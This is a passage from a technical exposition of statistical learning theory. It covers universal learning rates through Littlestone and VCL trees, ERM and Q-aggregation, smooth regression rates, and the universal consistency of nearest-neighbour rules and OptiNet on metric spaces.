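- The class requires arbitrarily slow rates: for every rule and every R that tends to zero, some realizable distribution keeps the error above a constant times R(n) at infinitely many n.

No class has 1/n² or 1/√n as its best universal rate.

No learner can learn faster than at an exponential rate when the class has three or more functions, because such a class always contains two that agree at some point x and differ at another point x′. If X is equally likely to be x or x′, then with probability 2^(−n) all n sample points equal x, and the learner has no information about the label at x′.

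Every finite class can be learned at the exponential rate. Suppose C has M members and the smallest nonzero error among them is ε. A member with nonzero error fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, so the probability that at least one such member fits them all is at most M(1 − ε)^n. For M = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, this bound drops below 0.01 at 225 examples.

### Littlestone trees

Thresholds on the real line have the same VC dimension as thresholds on the natural numbers, but their best universal rate is only 1/n. A structure called a Littlestone tree accounts for the difference. Each node is an input point with two branches, one for label 0 and one for label 1. C has such a tree if, for every finite path down from the root, some function in C assigns the labels along that path.

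Binary search produces such a tree for thresholds on the line. The root is 1/2. If its label is 1, the cut-off is at most 1/2, so the next node can be 1/4. Otherwise, the next node can be 3/4. There is another real number between any two, so the tree goes on forever.

Threshold classifiers on the natural numbers have no infinite Littlestone tree. If the root is 1,000 and its label is 1, the cut-off is one of finitely many numbers, so the tree below that branch has to end. A larger root allows a deeper tree, so there are finite trees of every depth. Bousquet and colleagues prove that the best rate is exponential exactly when C has no infinite Littlestone tree.

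A function class with an infinite tree cannot be learned faster than 1/n. Suppose a path through the tree is chosen by coin flips, and X takes only the points on that path, with probabilities p_1, p_2, p_3, … that fall very fast. The label of each point is the direction the path took there. At sample size n = 1/p_k, the k-th point is missing from the sample with probability about 1/e. The sample almost certainly contains no later point either, which matters because a later point would reveal which way the path turned at the k-th point. The label of the k-th point is then still a coin flip, so the expected error is at least about 0.18/n. This holds for every k, and a further argument finds one fixed path that is bad at infinitely many sample sizes.

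The exponential upper bound comes from a game. In each round, an opponent shows a point, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent reveals the label. Some function in C must fit all the labels revealed so far. If C has an infinite Littlestone tree, the opponent can walk down it and force a mistake in every round. If C has no such tree, a theorem of Gale and Stewart about infinite games gives the learner a strategy that makes only finitely many mistakes against any opponent.

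On random data, this strategy eventually stops making mistakes, but the number of examples it needs is random and could be large with non-negligible probability. Bousquet and colleagues therefore run it on many small batches drawn from half of the sample and let the resulting classifiers vote. For each distribution, there is a batch size b at which a classifier has zero error with probability at least 0.99. With 100 batches of that size, the vote can fail only if at least 50 of the classifiers have nonzero error, which has probability below 10^(−70). The learner does not know the right b, so it uses the other half of the sample to choose it.

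### VCL trees

A second kind of tree distinguishes classes with linear rates from those with arbitrarily slow rates. A VCL tree (for Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Littlestone) has one point at the root, two in each node of the next level, three in each node of the level after that, and so on. A node with k points has 2^k branches, one for each way of labelling them. As before, every finite path must match some function in C. A class requires arbitrarily slow rates exactly when it has an infinite VCL tree.

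If the VC dimension is V, no node can hold V + 1 points, so the tree stops after V levels. Classes of finite VC dimension therefore have a linear rate or better. In contrast, the class of all measurable functions on [0, 1] requires arbitrarily slow rates, because any tree whose nodes contain distinct points is a VCL tree for it. This agrees with the slow-rate theorem.

Some classes of infinite VC dimension can still be learned quickly. Divide a countable set of points into blocks of 1, 2, 3, … points, and let C contain every classifier that predicts 1 on some subset of a single block and 0 everywhere else. For every k, C can label the block of k points in every possible way, so its VC dimension is infinite and it has no uniform rate. But once a branch of a Littlestone tree gives label 1 to a point in the block of k points, at most 2^k classifiers remain possible, so the tree below must end.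 C therefore has no infinite Littlestone tree, and its best universal rate is exponential.

Even a rule that memorises the points labelled 1 and predicts 0 everywhere else achieves this. If all labels in a block of ten equally likely points are 1, the rule's expected error is 0.9^n, or about 0.00003 at n = 100. If the block has a million points, the expected error at n = 100 is 0.9999.

| Class | VC dimension | Best uniform rate | Best universal rate |
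|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more functions, finitely many | finite | 1/n | e^(−n) |
| Thresholds on the natural numbers | 1 | 1/n | e^(−n) |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1 | 1/n | 1/n |
| Subsets of a single block | infinite | none | e^(−n) |
| Subsets of a single block, or thresholds on a separate line | infinite | none | 1/n |
| All measurable functions on [0, 1] | infinite | none | arbitrarily slow |

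Discrete inputs can make geometric classes easier to learn too. Half-spaces in d dimensions have an infinite Littlestone tree, so their best rate is 1/n. But if the inputs are vectors of natural numbers and all the weights are positive, the rate becomes exponential, as it does for thresholds.

The earlier proof that arbitrarily slow rates can occur needed an infinite set of points on which C realises every labelling of every finite subset. An infinite VCL tree is a weaker requirement. Bousquet and colleagues construct a class C whose input points are the points of an infinite VCL tree, with one function for each infinite path. Any two points that C can label in all four ways belong to the same node, and each node is finite, so no such infinite set exists. The class still requires arbitrarily slow rates because it has an infinite VCL tree.

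When C has no infinite VCL tree, the algorithm behind the 1/n rate uses a strategy for a similar game. The strategy keeps making mistakes, but eventually, for some k, it correctly rules out one labelling of any k points. From then on, the problem resembles learning a class of VC dimension k − 1, for which known rules have error of order 1/n.

According to *Look buddy, it's transient, shifting like water* (2026), the constant in front of 1/n depends on a separate dimension, the largest k for which C has an infinite tree with k points in every node. For some classes, fixing the distribution does not improve even this constant. Antos and Lugosi found classes of every VC dimension V on which, for any rule, there is a realizable distribution that gives an error of nearly V/(2n) at infinitely many n.

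### Noisy labels

Bousquet and colleagues treated only the realizable case. Hanneke and Moran dropped this assumption and measured the excess over the best error in C. The same trees decide the rate, but there are now four possibilities:

| Class | Realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Infinite, no infinite Littlestone tree | e^(−n) | e^(−o(n)) |
| Infinite Littlestone tree, no infinite VCL tree | 1/n | o(n^(−1/2)) |
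| Infinite VCL tree | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

o(n) stands for anything that grows more slowly than n. A rate of e^(−o(n)) means that rules can reach any speed short of exponential, such as e^(−n/log n), but no rule is exponential on every distribution. Similarly, o(n^(−1/2)) means the excess shrinks faster than 1/√n, by a factor that may grow as slowly as we like.

For finite classes, noise changes the constants in the rate but not its form. If the second-best error in C exceeds the best by ε, the classifier with the lowest training error has an expected excess error of at most 2M e^(−ε²n/2). With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, this bound falls below 0.01 at about 9,800 examples, compared with 225 for the realizable bound.

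Thresholds on the natural numbers show why infinite classes don't have an exactly exponential rate. Let X = j with probability 2^(−j), and let every label be 0, except that noise flips each one to 1 with probability 1/10. In a rival distribution, the labels from some number i upwards are always 1. Data from the first distribution look like data from the rival if the noise flips every label from i upwards. For i = 11, about n/1,024 examples are that large, so this has a probability of roughly 10^(−n/1,024). A rule that does well on the rival must then predict 1 at i, which is wrong for the first distribution. For i = 21 the probability is roughly 10^(−n/1,048,576). Larger values of i give slower exponentials, so if a rule does well on every rival, its error on the first distribution must decay more slowly than all of them.

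The o(n^(−1/2)) rate arises because two classifiers' training errors can differ only on the points where the classifiers disagree. If they disagree with probability D, the difference between their training errors fluctuates by about √(D/n). On a fixed distribution, every good classifier in the class eventually lies close to some optimal one, so D goes to zero and the fluctuation shrinks faster than 1/√n. This argument does not give a uniform guarantee, because the worst distribution may change with n and keep D large.

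### A universally consistent rule as a component

The algorithms of Hanneke and Moran include a universally consistent rule, which they need when the best error in C is above the Bayes risk. In the two-point example of the opening section, the Bayes risk is 0.18, but the best constant classifier has an error of 0.34. If C contains only the two constant classifiers, the error of a universally consistent rule converges to 0.18. Its excess error over C therefore converges to −0.16, and a negative excess satisfies any rate.

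This leaves the case in which the best error in C equals the Bayes risk. Then there is an optimal classifier g* that functions in C approximate as closely as we like. If the labels were those of g*, the realizable algorithms would work. The learner does not know g*, so for each batch of b examples it tries all 2^b possible labellings of the inputs and trains one classifier on each. One of these labellings is the correct one. Fresh data then show which classifier in each batch has the lowest error, and the winners vote. (For classes with an infinite Littlestone tree, this last step needs a more delicate learning rule.)

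The learner cannot tell in advance which case it is in, so it runs both procedures and compares them on the final third of the sample. It keeps the class-based classifier unless its error on that third exceeds the consistent rule's by more than √(6ψ(n)/n), where e^(−ψ(n)) is the target rate. With ψ(n) = √n, this margin falls below the gap of 0.16 at about n = 55,000. With smaller samples, the algorithm may keep a constant classifier even though the consistent rule is better.

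The consistent rule has no guaranteed rate, but the algorithm doesn't need one, because the rule's error only has to fall below the best error in C eventually. The time this takes affects the constant for that distribution. The same rule shows that every class is learnable, though possibly at an arbitrarily slow rate.

### Choosing the lowest training error

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) returns a member of C with the lowest training error. Its uniform guarantees are nearly optimal in the realizable case, where the best uniform rate is V/n and ERM is worse by at most a factor of order log(n/V). ERM does less well on universal rates. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, assume that when several members of C fit the data equally well, ERM makes the worst possible choice among them. In the realizable case they find four rates: e^(−n), 1/n, log(n)/n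 and arbitrarily slow. The e^(−n) rate occurs only for finite classes, and arbitrarily slow rates occur for every class of infinite VC dimension that ERM can learn.

| Class | Best rule | Worst ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Thresholds on the natural numbers | e^(−n) | 1/n |
| Single natural numbers | e^(−n) | log(n)/n |
| Half-planes | 1/n | log(n)/n |
| Subsets with at least half of one block, blocks of 2, 4, 8, … points | e^(−n) | arbitrarily slow |

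For thresholds, the problem arises when all labels are 0. ERM must return some threshold, and the worst choice is just above the largest number in the sample. This threshold errs whenever the next number is larger than that. If X = j has probability 2^(−j), this happens with probability about 0.7/n. The rule that predicts 0 until it sees a 1 makes no errors here, but ERM cannot return "always 0" because it is not a threshold.

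The third class contains the classifiers that predict 1 at a single number and 0 everywhere else. Suppose again that all labels are 0, and that X takes 190 equally likely values. After 1,000 examples, the probability that at least one value has not appeared is about 0.62. The worst ERM predicts 1 at a missing value, so its expected error is about 0.0033, over three times 1/n. The error of a learner that predicts 0 until a 1 appears again falls exponentially fast.

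ERM can also fail completely. Let C contain all finite subsets of [0, 1] and the whole interval, let X be uniform, and let every label be 1. ERM can then choose the set of training inputs, which fits the data perfectly but has error 1 at every sample size. In the agnostic case, *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) finds three possible rates for ERM: e^(−n), o(n^(−1/2)) and arbitrarily slow.

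### Uniform and universal guarantees in one algorithm

An algorithm with an excellent universal rate may have a poor uniform one. In *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026) study whether one algorithm can achieve good rates of both kinds. They consider regression with squared error, where the learner is given M functions and aims to predict about as well as the best of them.

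ERM has an exponential universal rate here, for the same reason as in classification. But its worst-case excess error is of order √(log M / n), and no method that returns a single function from the list can improve on that order. Averaging several functions can reduce it to order log(M)/n, because the squared error of an average equals the average squared error minus the variance of the predictions. For example, if the labels are fair coin flips, always predicting 0 and always predicting 1 each have an expected squared error of 0.5. Their average, always predicting 1/2, has an error of 0.25, and the difference of 0.25 is the variance of the two predictions.

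Most averaging methods, however, can still give some weight to a bad function at any sample size. Let X and Y be independent fair coin flips, and let the list contain f_0, which always predicts 1/2, and f_1, which predicts the value of X. The best choice is f_0. The star estimator, an averaging method with the optimal uniform rate, gives some weight to f_1 whenever more than half of the labels match X. This happens in about half of all samples, and the expected excess risk is exactly 1/(8n).

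Q-aggregation chooses its weights by minimising

½ (training error of the average) + ½ (average training error of the functions).

The first term favours hedging, and the second penalises any weight on a poor function. In the example, f_1 gets no weight unless more than five eighths of the labels match X. By Hoeffding's inequality, this happens with probability at most e^(−n/32), or about 3 × 10^(−14) at n = 1,000. Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that Q-aggregation has both guarantees for every finite list of functions.

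For some infinite lists of functions, no algorithm learns fast both on every fixed distribution and in the worst case. For any function φ(n) ≥ 4, up to constants and at infinitely many n, either the probability of a positive excess error is at least e^(−n/φ(n)) on one fixed distribution, or the worst-case excess error is at least 1/φ(n). With φ(n) = √n, for instance, an algorithm cannot beat both e^(−√n) for the probability and 1/√n for the worst-case excess error. Using Q-aggregation to combine an algorithm that is fast on each fixed distribution with one that is fast in the worst case reaches this limit.

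### Smooth regression functions

A user may have no particular list or class in mind but expect η to change gradually. Smoothness alone gives no rate, as the previous section showed, so the user also has to assume a limit on how fast η can change. For smoothness β between 0 and 1, the condition is

|η(x) − η(z)| ≤ A‖x − z‖^β

for some constant A. For β = 1 it bounds the slope. For larger β, a polynomial must approximate η near each point with an error of at most a constant times the distance to the power β. Suppose also that X lies in the unit cube in d dimensions.

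For β = 1, a histogram estimate shows which rate to expect. With cubes of side h, values of η inside one cube differ by at most a constant times h, so the squared bias is of order h². Each cube holds about nh^d examples, so the noise adds a squared error of order 1/(nh^d). The two terms are equal at h = n^(−1/(d+2)), where the squared error is of order n^(−2/(d+2)). For general β, replacing h² by h^(2β) gives

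n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

Stone proved in 1982 that no estimate has a better worst-case rate. The reason is that the true function could have a small bump of height about h^β in each cube of side h, pointing up or down at random. Detecting a bump's direction takes about 1/h^(2β) examples in its cube. If h = n^(−1/(2β+d)), each cube contains only about that many, so the learner gets a fixed share of the directions wrong and has a squared error of order h^(2β).

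For β = 1 and d = 10, the rate is n^(−1/6), so halving the squared error takes 2^6 = 64 times as much data. The value of n^(−1/6) is 0.1 at a million examples, 0.05 at 64 million and 0.01 at 10^12. For comparison, when labels are 0 and 1, always predicting 1/2 has a squared distance from η of at most 0.25. At a million examples, the best cubes have a side of about 0.32, so an average over one of them is hardly local.

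The following table gives the factor by which the sample must grow to halve the squared error:

| Dimension d | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 64 | 11 | 4 |
| 100 | 2 × 10^15 | 7 × 10^7 | 2,048 |

Greater smoothness allows much faster learning in high dimensions, but a user rarely has grounds to assume that η is very smooth in all 100 directions.

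Fixing the distribution hardly improves these rates. Antos, Györfi and Kohler proved that for every estimate and every sequence b_n that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a fixed η of the given smoothness for which the estimate's squared error exceeds b_n n^(−2β/(2β+d)) at infinitely many n. In this respect smooth functions are more like thresholds on the line than thresholds on the natural numbers.

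Classification can still be much faster than estimation. Suppose that η has a slope of at most 1 and always differs from 1/2 by at least 0.1, which is possible if the two classes occupy separate regions. Once the cubes are small enough that η varies by less than 0.1 inside each one, they don't need to shrink further. The majority label in each cube only has to match the more likely class there, and the probability that it doesn't falls exponentially with n.

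### Letting held-out data choose

The best cube size depends on β and A, which the user does not know. Data splitting gets around this. One half of the sample builds several candidate estimates, say histograms with cubes of side 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and the other half measures their squared errors. The rule keeps the candidate with the lowest measured error. With M candidates and m held-out examples, its expected squared distance from η is at most

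2 × (smallest expected squared distance among the candidates) + (a constant) × (1 + log M)/m.

The second term is small because the measurement is most precise for good candidates. If a candidate f has squared distance D from η, the difference between (f(X) − Y)² and (η(X) − Y)² on one held-out example has mean D and variance at most 4D. Averaged over m examples, the difference fluctuates by at most about 2√(D/m), which is less than half of D when D is above 16/m. With m = 500,000, the held-out data can therefore compare candidates reliably down to squared distances of about 0.00003.

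With a million examples, there are about 20 candidate sizes, so the error added by choosing among them is negligible compared with n^(−1/6) = 0.1. If η has bounded slope, one of the sizes is within a factor of two of the best one, and the rule reaches the rate n^(−2/(d+2)) up to a constant.

The rule is also universally consistent. One of the candidates always has a side h close to n^(−1/(2d)), so h goes to zero and nh^d goes to infinity as n grows. By Stone's theorem, the error of this candidate goes to zero for every distribution, and the error of the chosen candidate is at most about twice as large. The rule can therefore be used without knowing whether η is smooth, and the rate still holds if it is.

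Estimates that are constant inside each cube do not benefit from smoothness beyond β = 1. Adding candidates that fit a line or a polynomial in each cube, with values cut off outside [0, 1], remedies this but makes log M slightly larger. Structural risk minimization chooses among classes of classifiers in the same way, but with a penalty instead of held-out data.

Choosing the cube size on held-out data also helps when the inputs have fewer dimensions than they appear to have. If there are ten measurements but all inputs lie on a two-dimensional surface, only about 1/h² cubes contain any data, so the noise term is of order 1/(nh²) and the best rate for β = 1 is n^(−1/2). At a million examples this is 0.001 instead of 0.1. The best cubes are now much smaller, with a side of about 0.03, and this size can be chosen using the held-out half of the sample without knowing that the surface exists.

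## On which input spaces is universal consistency possible?

The consistency theorems so far concern inputs that are lists of d numbers. But a heart tracing is a curve, and a DNA sequence is a string of letters with no fixed length. The nearest-neighbour rule needs only a distance between any two inputs, so we can run it on either. Its natural setting is a metric space, which is a set with a distance that is symmetric, is zero only between a point and itself, and obeys the triangle inequality. Most spaces in use are also separable, meaning that some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point, as the rational numbers do on the line.

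### Where Stone's proof uses geometry

For the k-nearest-neighbour rule, two of Stone's three conditions carry over to any separable metric space. The largest weight is still 1/k, and the k nearest neighbours still converge to X when k/n → 0. Only condition (i), which prevents an improbable region from receiving much of the weight, relied on the cones of Stone's lemma, which limit how many points can share a nearest neighbour. In the earlier example of an origin and 2d points on the axes, that number grows with d, so it has no limit in infinitely many dimensions.

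Cérou and Guyader (2006), in *Nearest neighbor classification in infinite dimension*, replaced the cones with a condition on averages. Let r be the distance from x to its (k+1)-th nearest example. The k nearest examples then behave like k independent draws from the ball of radius r around x, so for large k their average label is close to the average of η over that ball. The rule works if these averages recover η. Writing μ for the distribution of the inputs and B_r(x) for the ball, the requirement is

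(1/μ(B_r(x))) ∫ η dμ over B_r(x) → η(x) as r → 0, for almost every x.

This is the Besicovitch condition, which holds for every distribution on a finite-dimensional normed space. On a separable metric space, it implies that the rule is weakly consistent.

The original theorem had a slightly weaker condition, requiring only that at each small radius the average be close to η(x) for most x. The exceptional points could change with the radius. Even if only 1 percent of points have a bad average at each radius, every point could have one at some small radius. The nearest-neighbour rule uses a different radius at each point, so the radius could be bad at every point at once. Cérou later noticed that the proof needs convergence at almost every point. *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension* (Pestov, 2025), the third paper in a series with that title, reports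 the correction and shows that the weaker condition is insufficient.

### A distribution on which nearest neighbours fail

Preiss found a distribution that violates the condition in Hilbert space, the space of infinite lists of numbers whose squares have a finite sum. The following version has the same structure.

In this example, the origin has probability 1/4 and label 1. The other 3/4 is divided equally among a million tiny clusters at distance 1 from the origin, each in its own perpendicular direction. Any two clusters are about √2 apart, so every point in a cluster is closer to the origin than to any other cluster. Each cluster repeats the design on a much smaller scale, with a centre labelled 1 and a great many smaller clusters around it in new perpendicular directions. The centres of the million clusters have total probability 1/8, the centres one level down have 1/16, and so on, so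 all centres together have probability 1/2. The other half lies on points that are not centres at any level, and these have label 0. The label is a function of the input, so L* = 0.

If a point x has label 0, a ball around it with radius slightly above 1 contains the origin, which has probability 0.25, and the cluster of x, which has probability 0.00000075. The average of η over this ball is about 0.999998, but η(x) = 0. The average is also close to 1 over a much smaller ball that just reaches the centre of x's own cluster, and over a similar ball at every level below if the number of clusters grows fast enough from level to level. There are therefore arbitrarily small radii at which the average is close to 1.

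Now let k = √n. At n = 10^10 the rule uses 100,000 neighbours. The sample contains only about 7,500 examples from the cluster of x and about 2.5 billion copies of the origin, so the vote is 1 everywhere and the error is 1/2. At n = 2 × 10^12 the neighbours cover most of the cluster, where label 0 has the majority, and the error falls to about 1/4. At n = 10^14 the rule uses 10 million neighbours, and the sample contains about 12.5 million copies of the cluster's centre. If the cluster consists of a million smaller ones, only about 60 examples share the smaller cluster of x, so the vote is 1 again and the error returns to 1/2.

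Pestov's proof makes this precise for any choice of k with k/n → 0, including k = 1. At each level, it picks a sample size so large that every centre at that level appears at least k times, then puts so many clusters on the next level that hardly any of them contains k/2 examples. Along these sample sizes, the predictions converge to 1 everywhere. The distribution depends on how k grows, so a different schedule for k may succeed on it, but that schedule fails on another distribution.

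With k = 1, this also violates Cover and Hart's bound, under which the nearest-neighbour rule has at most twice the Bayes risk in the limit. The Bayes risk here is zero, so the error should tend to zero, but it keeps returning to 1/2.

### Nagata dimension

The construction needs many points that are all closer to a common centre than to each other. Nagata dimension, a notion from topology, measures how many such points there can be. Its definition uses families of balls in which no ball contains the centre of another. The space has Nagata dimension at most δ if, for some scale s > 0, no point lies in more than δ + 1 balls of any such family with radii below s.

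The real line has dimension 1. The plane has dimension 4, because five balls of radius 1 centred at the corners of a regular pentagon can all contain its centre while no ball contains another corner. The 60-degree argument that proves Stone's lemma shows that six such balls are impossible. This dimension is finite in ℝ^d for every d, though its exact value is unknown for most d. In Hilbert space it is infinite at every scale.

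A space is sigma-finite dimensional if it is a countable union of pieces that each have finite Nagata dimension within the whole space, possibly at different scales. For complete separable metric spaces (complete means that no limit points are missing), the following statements are equivalent:

- The k-nearest-neighbour rule is universally consistent when k → ∞ and k/n → 0.
- The Besicovitch condition holds for every distribution.
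- The space is sigma-finite dimensional.
- The error of the single-nearest-neighbour rule is at most 2L* in the limit, for every distribution.

Preiss announced the equivalence of the Besicovitch condition and sigma-finite dimension in 1983, and Assouad and Quentin de Gromard published a full proof of the harder direction in 2006. Collins, Kumari and Pestov (2020) extended Stone's argument to sigma-finite dimensional spaces. Pestov's 2025 paper proved the missing step, that the rule fails on all other spaces.

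Some of those other spaces are finite-dimensional in the common sense that a fixed number of balls of half the radius always suffices to cover a ball. One is the Heisenberg group, which is ordinary three-dimensional space with an unusual distance, under which a small vertical step of length t counts as √t. Its Nagata dimension is infinite, however, and it is not sigma-finite dimensional either. Kumari and Pestov (2023), in the second paper of the series, used the original form of Cérou and Guyader's theorem to conclude that the rule is universally consistent there, but Pestov has withdrawn that claim.

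Nearest neighbours can fail even on the real line, if the usual metric is replaced by another with the same convergent sequences. The proof embeds a space constructed by Davies, which has two different measures, with total masses 1/3 and 2/3, that agree on every ball of radius less than 1. Suppose the smaller measure describes the inputs with label 1 and the larger those with label 0. The average of η over every small ball is then exactly 1/2, so a vote among an odd number of examples from such a ball is a coin flip, whereas always predicting 0 has an error of only 1/3.

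### A consistent rule always exists on separable spaces

These spaces are still learnable, even though nearest neighbours fail on them. The points of any uncountable complete separable metric space can be matched one to one with the points of the interval [0, 1] so that measurable sets correspond to measurable sets. We can therefore translate every input into a number, run Stone's nearest-neighbour vote on the numbers, and get a universally consistent rule. The translation does not preserve distances, so the rule is of little practical use, but it shows that the distance determines which rules work, not whether any rule works.

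Biau, Bunea and Wegkamp found a more natural method for separable Hilbert spaces. Their rule keeps only the first d coordinates of each input, for a suitable d, and classifies by a nearest-neighbour vote on them. It requires coordinates, which a general metric space lacks. In *Nearest-Neighbor Sample Compression* (2017), Kontorovich, Sabato and Weiss studied a rule that needs only distances. They proved it consistent on spaces of finite dimension and found that it also succeeds in an infinite-dimensional example where the k-nearest-neighbour rule fails.

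### OptiNet

Hanneke, Kontorovich and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Bayes Consistency in Metric Spaces*, modified this rule and called the result OptiNet. It allows any countable set of labels and works as follows:

1. List the candidate scales γ, which are all the distances between sample points, plus infinity.
2. For each γ, build a γ-net of the sample. This is a set of sample points that are at least γ apart and to which no further sample point can be added.
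3. Assign every sample point to its closest net point. This divides the sample into cells.
4. Label each net point with the majority label in its cell.
5. Compute an upper bound on the true error of the classifier that gives a new input the label of its closest net point.
6. Keep the scale with the lowest bound.

The bound in step 5 rests on compression. A few examples determine the whole classifier: the net points fix the cells, and one further example per cell is enough to specify its label. If the net has m/2 points, at most m examples are involved, and the other n − m act as fresh test data. There are at most (2en/m)^m ways to choose the examples, so a union bound over all of them costs about m ln(2en/m). With α for the training error, δ for the permitted probability of failure and A = m ln(2en/m) + ln(2n/δ), the bound is

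Q = [nα + √(8nαA) + 9A] / (n − m).

In the Hilbert space example, with n = 10^10 and δ = 1/n², three of the scales give the following values:

| Cells | Net points | Training error | Bound Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one cell | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The origin and each of the million clusters | 1,000,001 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Every distinct input in its own cell | over 6 billion | 0 | at least 1 |

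OptiNet therefore selects the clusters over both extremes. Within each cluster, label 0 has two thirds of the probability, so the majority label is 0 and is wrong only at the centres inside the clusters. These centres have a total probability of 1/4. The k-nearest-neighbour vote has error 1/2 at this sample size. With enough data, OptiNet can move to the next level, where the error is 1/8, and so on.

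Cells work here because they do not overlap, so the origin's label affects predictions only in the one cell that contains it. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, the origin dominates the vote for points in all million clusters, which gives it far more influence than its probability of 1/4 would suggest. In Euclidean space, the cones limit this kind of repetition. A partition prevents it in any space, so Euclidean geometry is not needed.

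### Why OptiNet is consistent

The proof follows the outline of Stone's but uses different functions to approximate η. Stone's were continuous and zero outside a bounded region. Such approximations break down in infinitely many dimensions, so Hanneke and colleagues use Lipschitz functions, which have bounded slope. These can approximate η as closely as we like, on average, for any distribution on any metric space. Averaging η and its approximation over the cells of a partition cannot increase the average gap between them, again because the cells do not overlap. If almost all the probability lies in cells of small diameter, predicting the majority label in each cell then gives an error close to L*.

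The other change is that the γ-net may grow forever, though more slowly than n, whereas in a bounded region of finite dimension its size has a fixed limit. Because the space is separable, it can be divided into countably many pieces of diameter below γ, each containing at most one net point. The probability that a new example falls into a piece that earlier examples have missed tends to zero, so the number of occupied pieces divided by n also tends to zero.

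For a fixed γ, m/n therefore goes to zero, and so do the terms that the bound adds to the training error. This step needs the factor ln(2en/m), because with ln n in its place, as in the 2017 rule, the added terms would not vanish if m were of order n/log n. For any tolerance, some fixed γ eventually has a bound within that tolerance of L*. OptiNet picks the γ with the lowest bound, which is at least as good, and its true error exceeds that bound with probability at most δ. If δ shrinks with n so that its values have a finite sum, for example δ = 1/n², the true error converges to L* with probability one by the Borel–Cantelli lemma.

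OptiNet runs in time proportional to n². Users who distrust the constants in Q can instead choose the scale on held-out data, which also preserves consistency. Hanneke and colleagues leave open how fast OptiNet's error falls under assumptions that permit a rate.

### Essential separability

The proof requires only that the distribution put all its probability on a separable part of the space. Hanneke and colleagues call a metric space essentially separable if every probability distribution on it does this. They prove that OptiNet is strongly universally consistent on every essentially separable space, and that no rule is even weakly universally consistent on any other metric space. OptiNet is therefore optimistically universal, meaning that it is universally consistent on every metric space where some rule is.

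It is hard to say whether any other metric spaces exist. The simplest candidate is the interval [0, 1] with the distance between any two different points set to 1. No countable set comes close to every point, so the space is not separable. Distances don't help predict one point's label from another's, because all different points are equally far apart. A distribution concentrated on countably many points is still easy to learn by memorising labels. The possible obstacle to universal consistency is a distribution that gives every single point probability zero.

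A distribution on a metric space must assign a probability to every open set, and under this distance every set of points is open. The uniform distribution is therefore not an example, because it assigns a length only to sufficiently regular sets, and no extension of it to all subsets preserves length when a set is shifted. The question is whether any distribution can assign a probability to every subset of [0, 1] and zero to every single point.

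The standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, are not known to settle this. Suppose a set carries such a distribution, and any union of null sets is also null when there are fewer of them than points in the set. Set theorists call the size of such a set a real-valued measurable cardinal. ZFC cannot prove that such sizes exist, assuming ZFC is consistent. Nobody has proved that they do not exist, and most set theorists expect that no such proof is possible. If no such size exists, every metric space is essentially separable and OptiNet always works. If one exists, a metric space is an exception exactly when it contains a set of that many points, each at some positive distance from all the others.

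Cérou and Guyader had earlier argued that separability matters, using an unusual distance on the interval [0, 1]. The point 0 is at distance 1 from every other point, and all other points are at distance 2 from each other. Half the probability is at 0, with label 0, and the other half is uniform on the rest, with label 1. The nearest neighbours of almost every new point are copies of 0, so the error tends to 1/2. This is like the Hilbert space example with uncountably many clusters. Pestov (2020), in *A learning problem whose consistency is equivalent to the non-existence of real-valued …*, pointed out that the example assumes a uniform distribution defined on all subsets of the interval, so it is valid only if there is a real-valued measurable cardinal no larger than the set of real numbers.

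Under that assumption, a counting argument shows why every rule fails. There is a family of labellings, as numerous as the points, in which any two disagree with probability at least some ε > 0. We can draw the true labelling at random from this family so that each single labelling has probability zero. For a fixed infinite sequence of inputs, the rule can output only countably many classifiers over all sample sizes and all possible labels, and each is within ε/2 of at most one labelling in the family. Countably many labellings have total probability zero, so the true one is almost surely not within ε/2 of any of these classifiers. The error therefore stays at ε/2 or more at every sample size, although L* = 0. Hanneke and colleagues use a different construction when the smallest measurable cardinal is larger than the set of real numbers.

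These exceptions have no practical importance, since ordinary data spaces are separable. But they show that whether universal consistency is possible on a metric space does not depend on its dimension.

### When mistakes have different sizes

So far every wrong label has had the same loss. In other problems the loss depends on how wrong the prediction is, and we can measure it by a distance between labels, such as the absolute difference between two numbers or the number of edits needed to turn one string into another. The risk of a rule is then the expected distance between its prediction and the true label. If these distances have an upper limit, a region that the sample has missed adds at most its probability times that limit to the risk, and this product goes to zero as the sample grows. Without a limit, even a very improbable region can add a lot to the risk.

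Tsir Cohen, Hanneke and Kontorovich (2026), in *Realizable Bayes-Consistency for General Metric Losses*, give an example in which every learning rule has infinite risk at every sample size, although the lowest achievable risk is zero. Let X be uniform on (0, 1) and cut the interval at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so that the k-th piece has length 2^(−k). A coin flip for each piece decides whether its label is always 0 or always 2^(2k+1). If the sample has no examples from the k-th piece, the losses under the two possible labels add up to at least 2^(−k) × 2^(2k+1) = 2^(k+1), whatever the rule predicts. With probability at least 1/2, the piece therefore adds 2^k or more to the risk. Every sample misses infinitely many pieces, so the risk is infinite.

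One solution is to restrict the distribution. MedNet, a successor of OptiNet that Tsir Cohen and Kontorovich published in 2022, is strongly consistent if the expected distance from Y to some fixed label is finite. This condition corresponds to the finite mean that the local averaging theorems required of unbounded labels. The example shows that a finite Bayes risk is not enough.

The other option is to restrict the function class, and the 2026 paper determines exactly which classes work in the realizable case. Its condition uses a Littlestone tree with two labels at each node, where the distance between the labels at depth k is at least γ_k, and γ_k grows without limit. As before, each finite path must match some function in the class. If the class has no infinite tree of this kind, there is a rule whose risk goes to zero with probability one on every realizable distribution. Otherwise, for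 every rule there is a realizable distribution on which its risk is infinite at every sample size.

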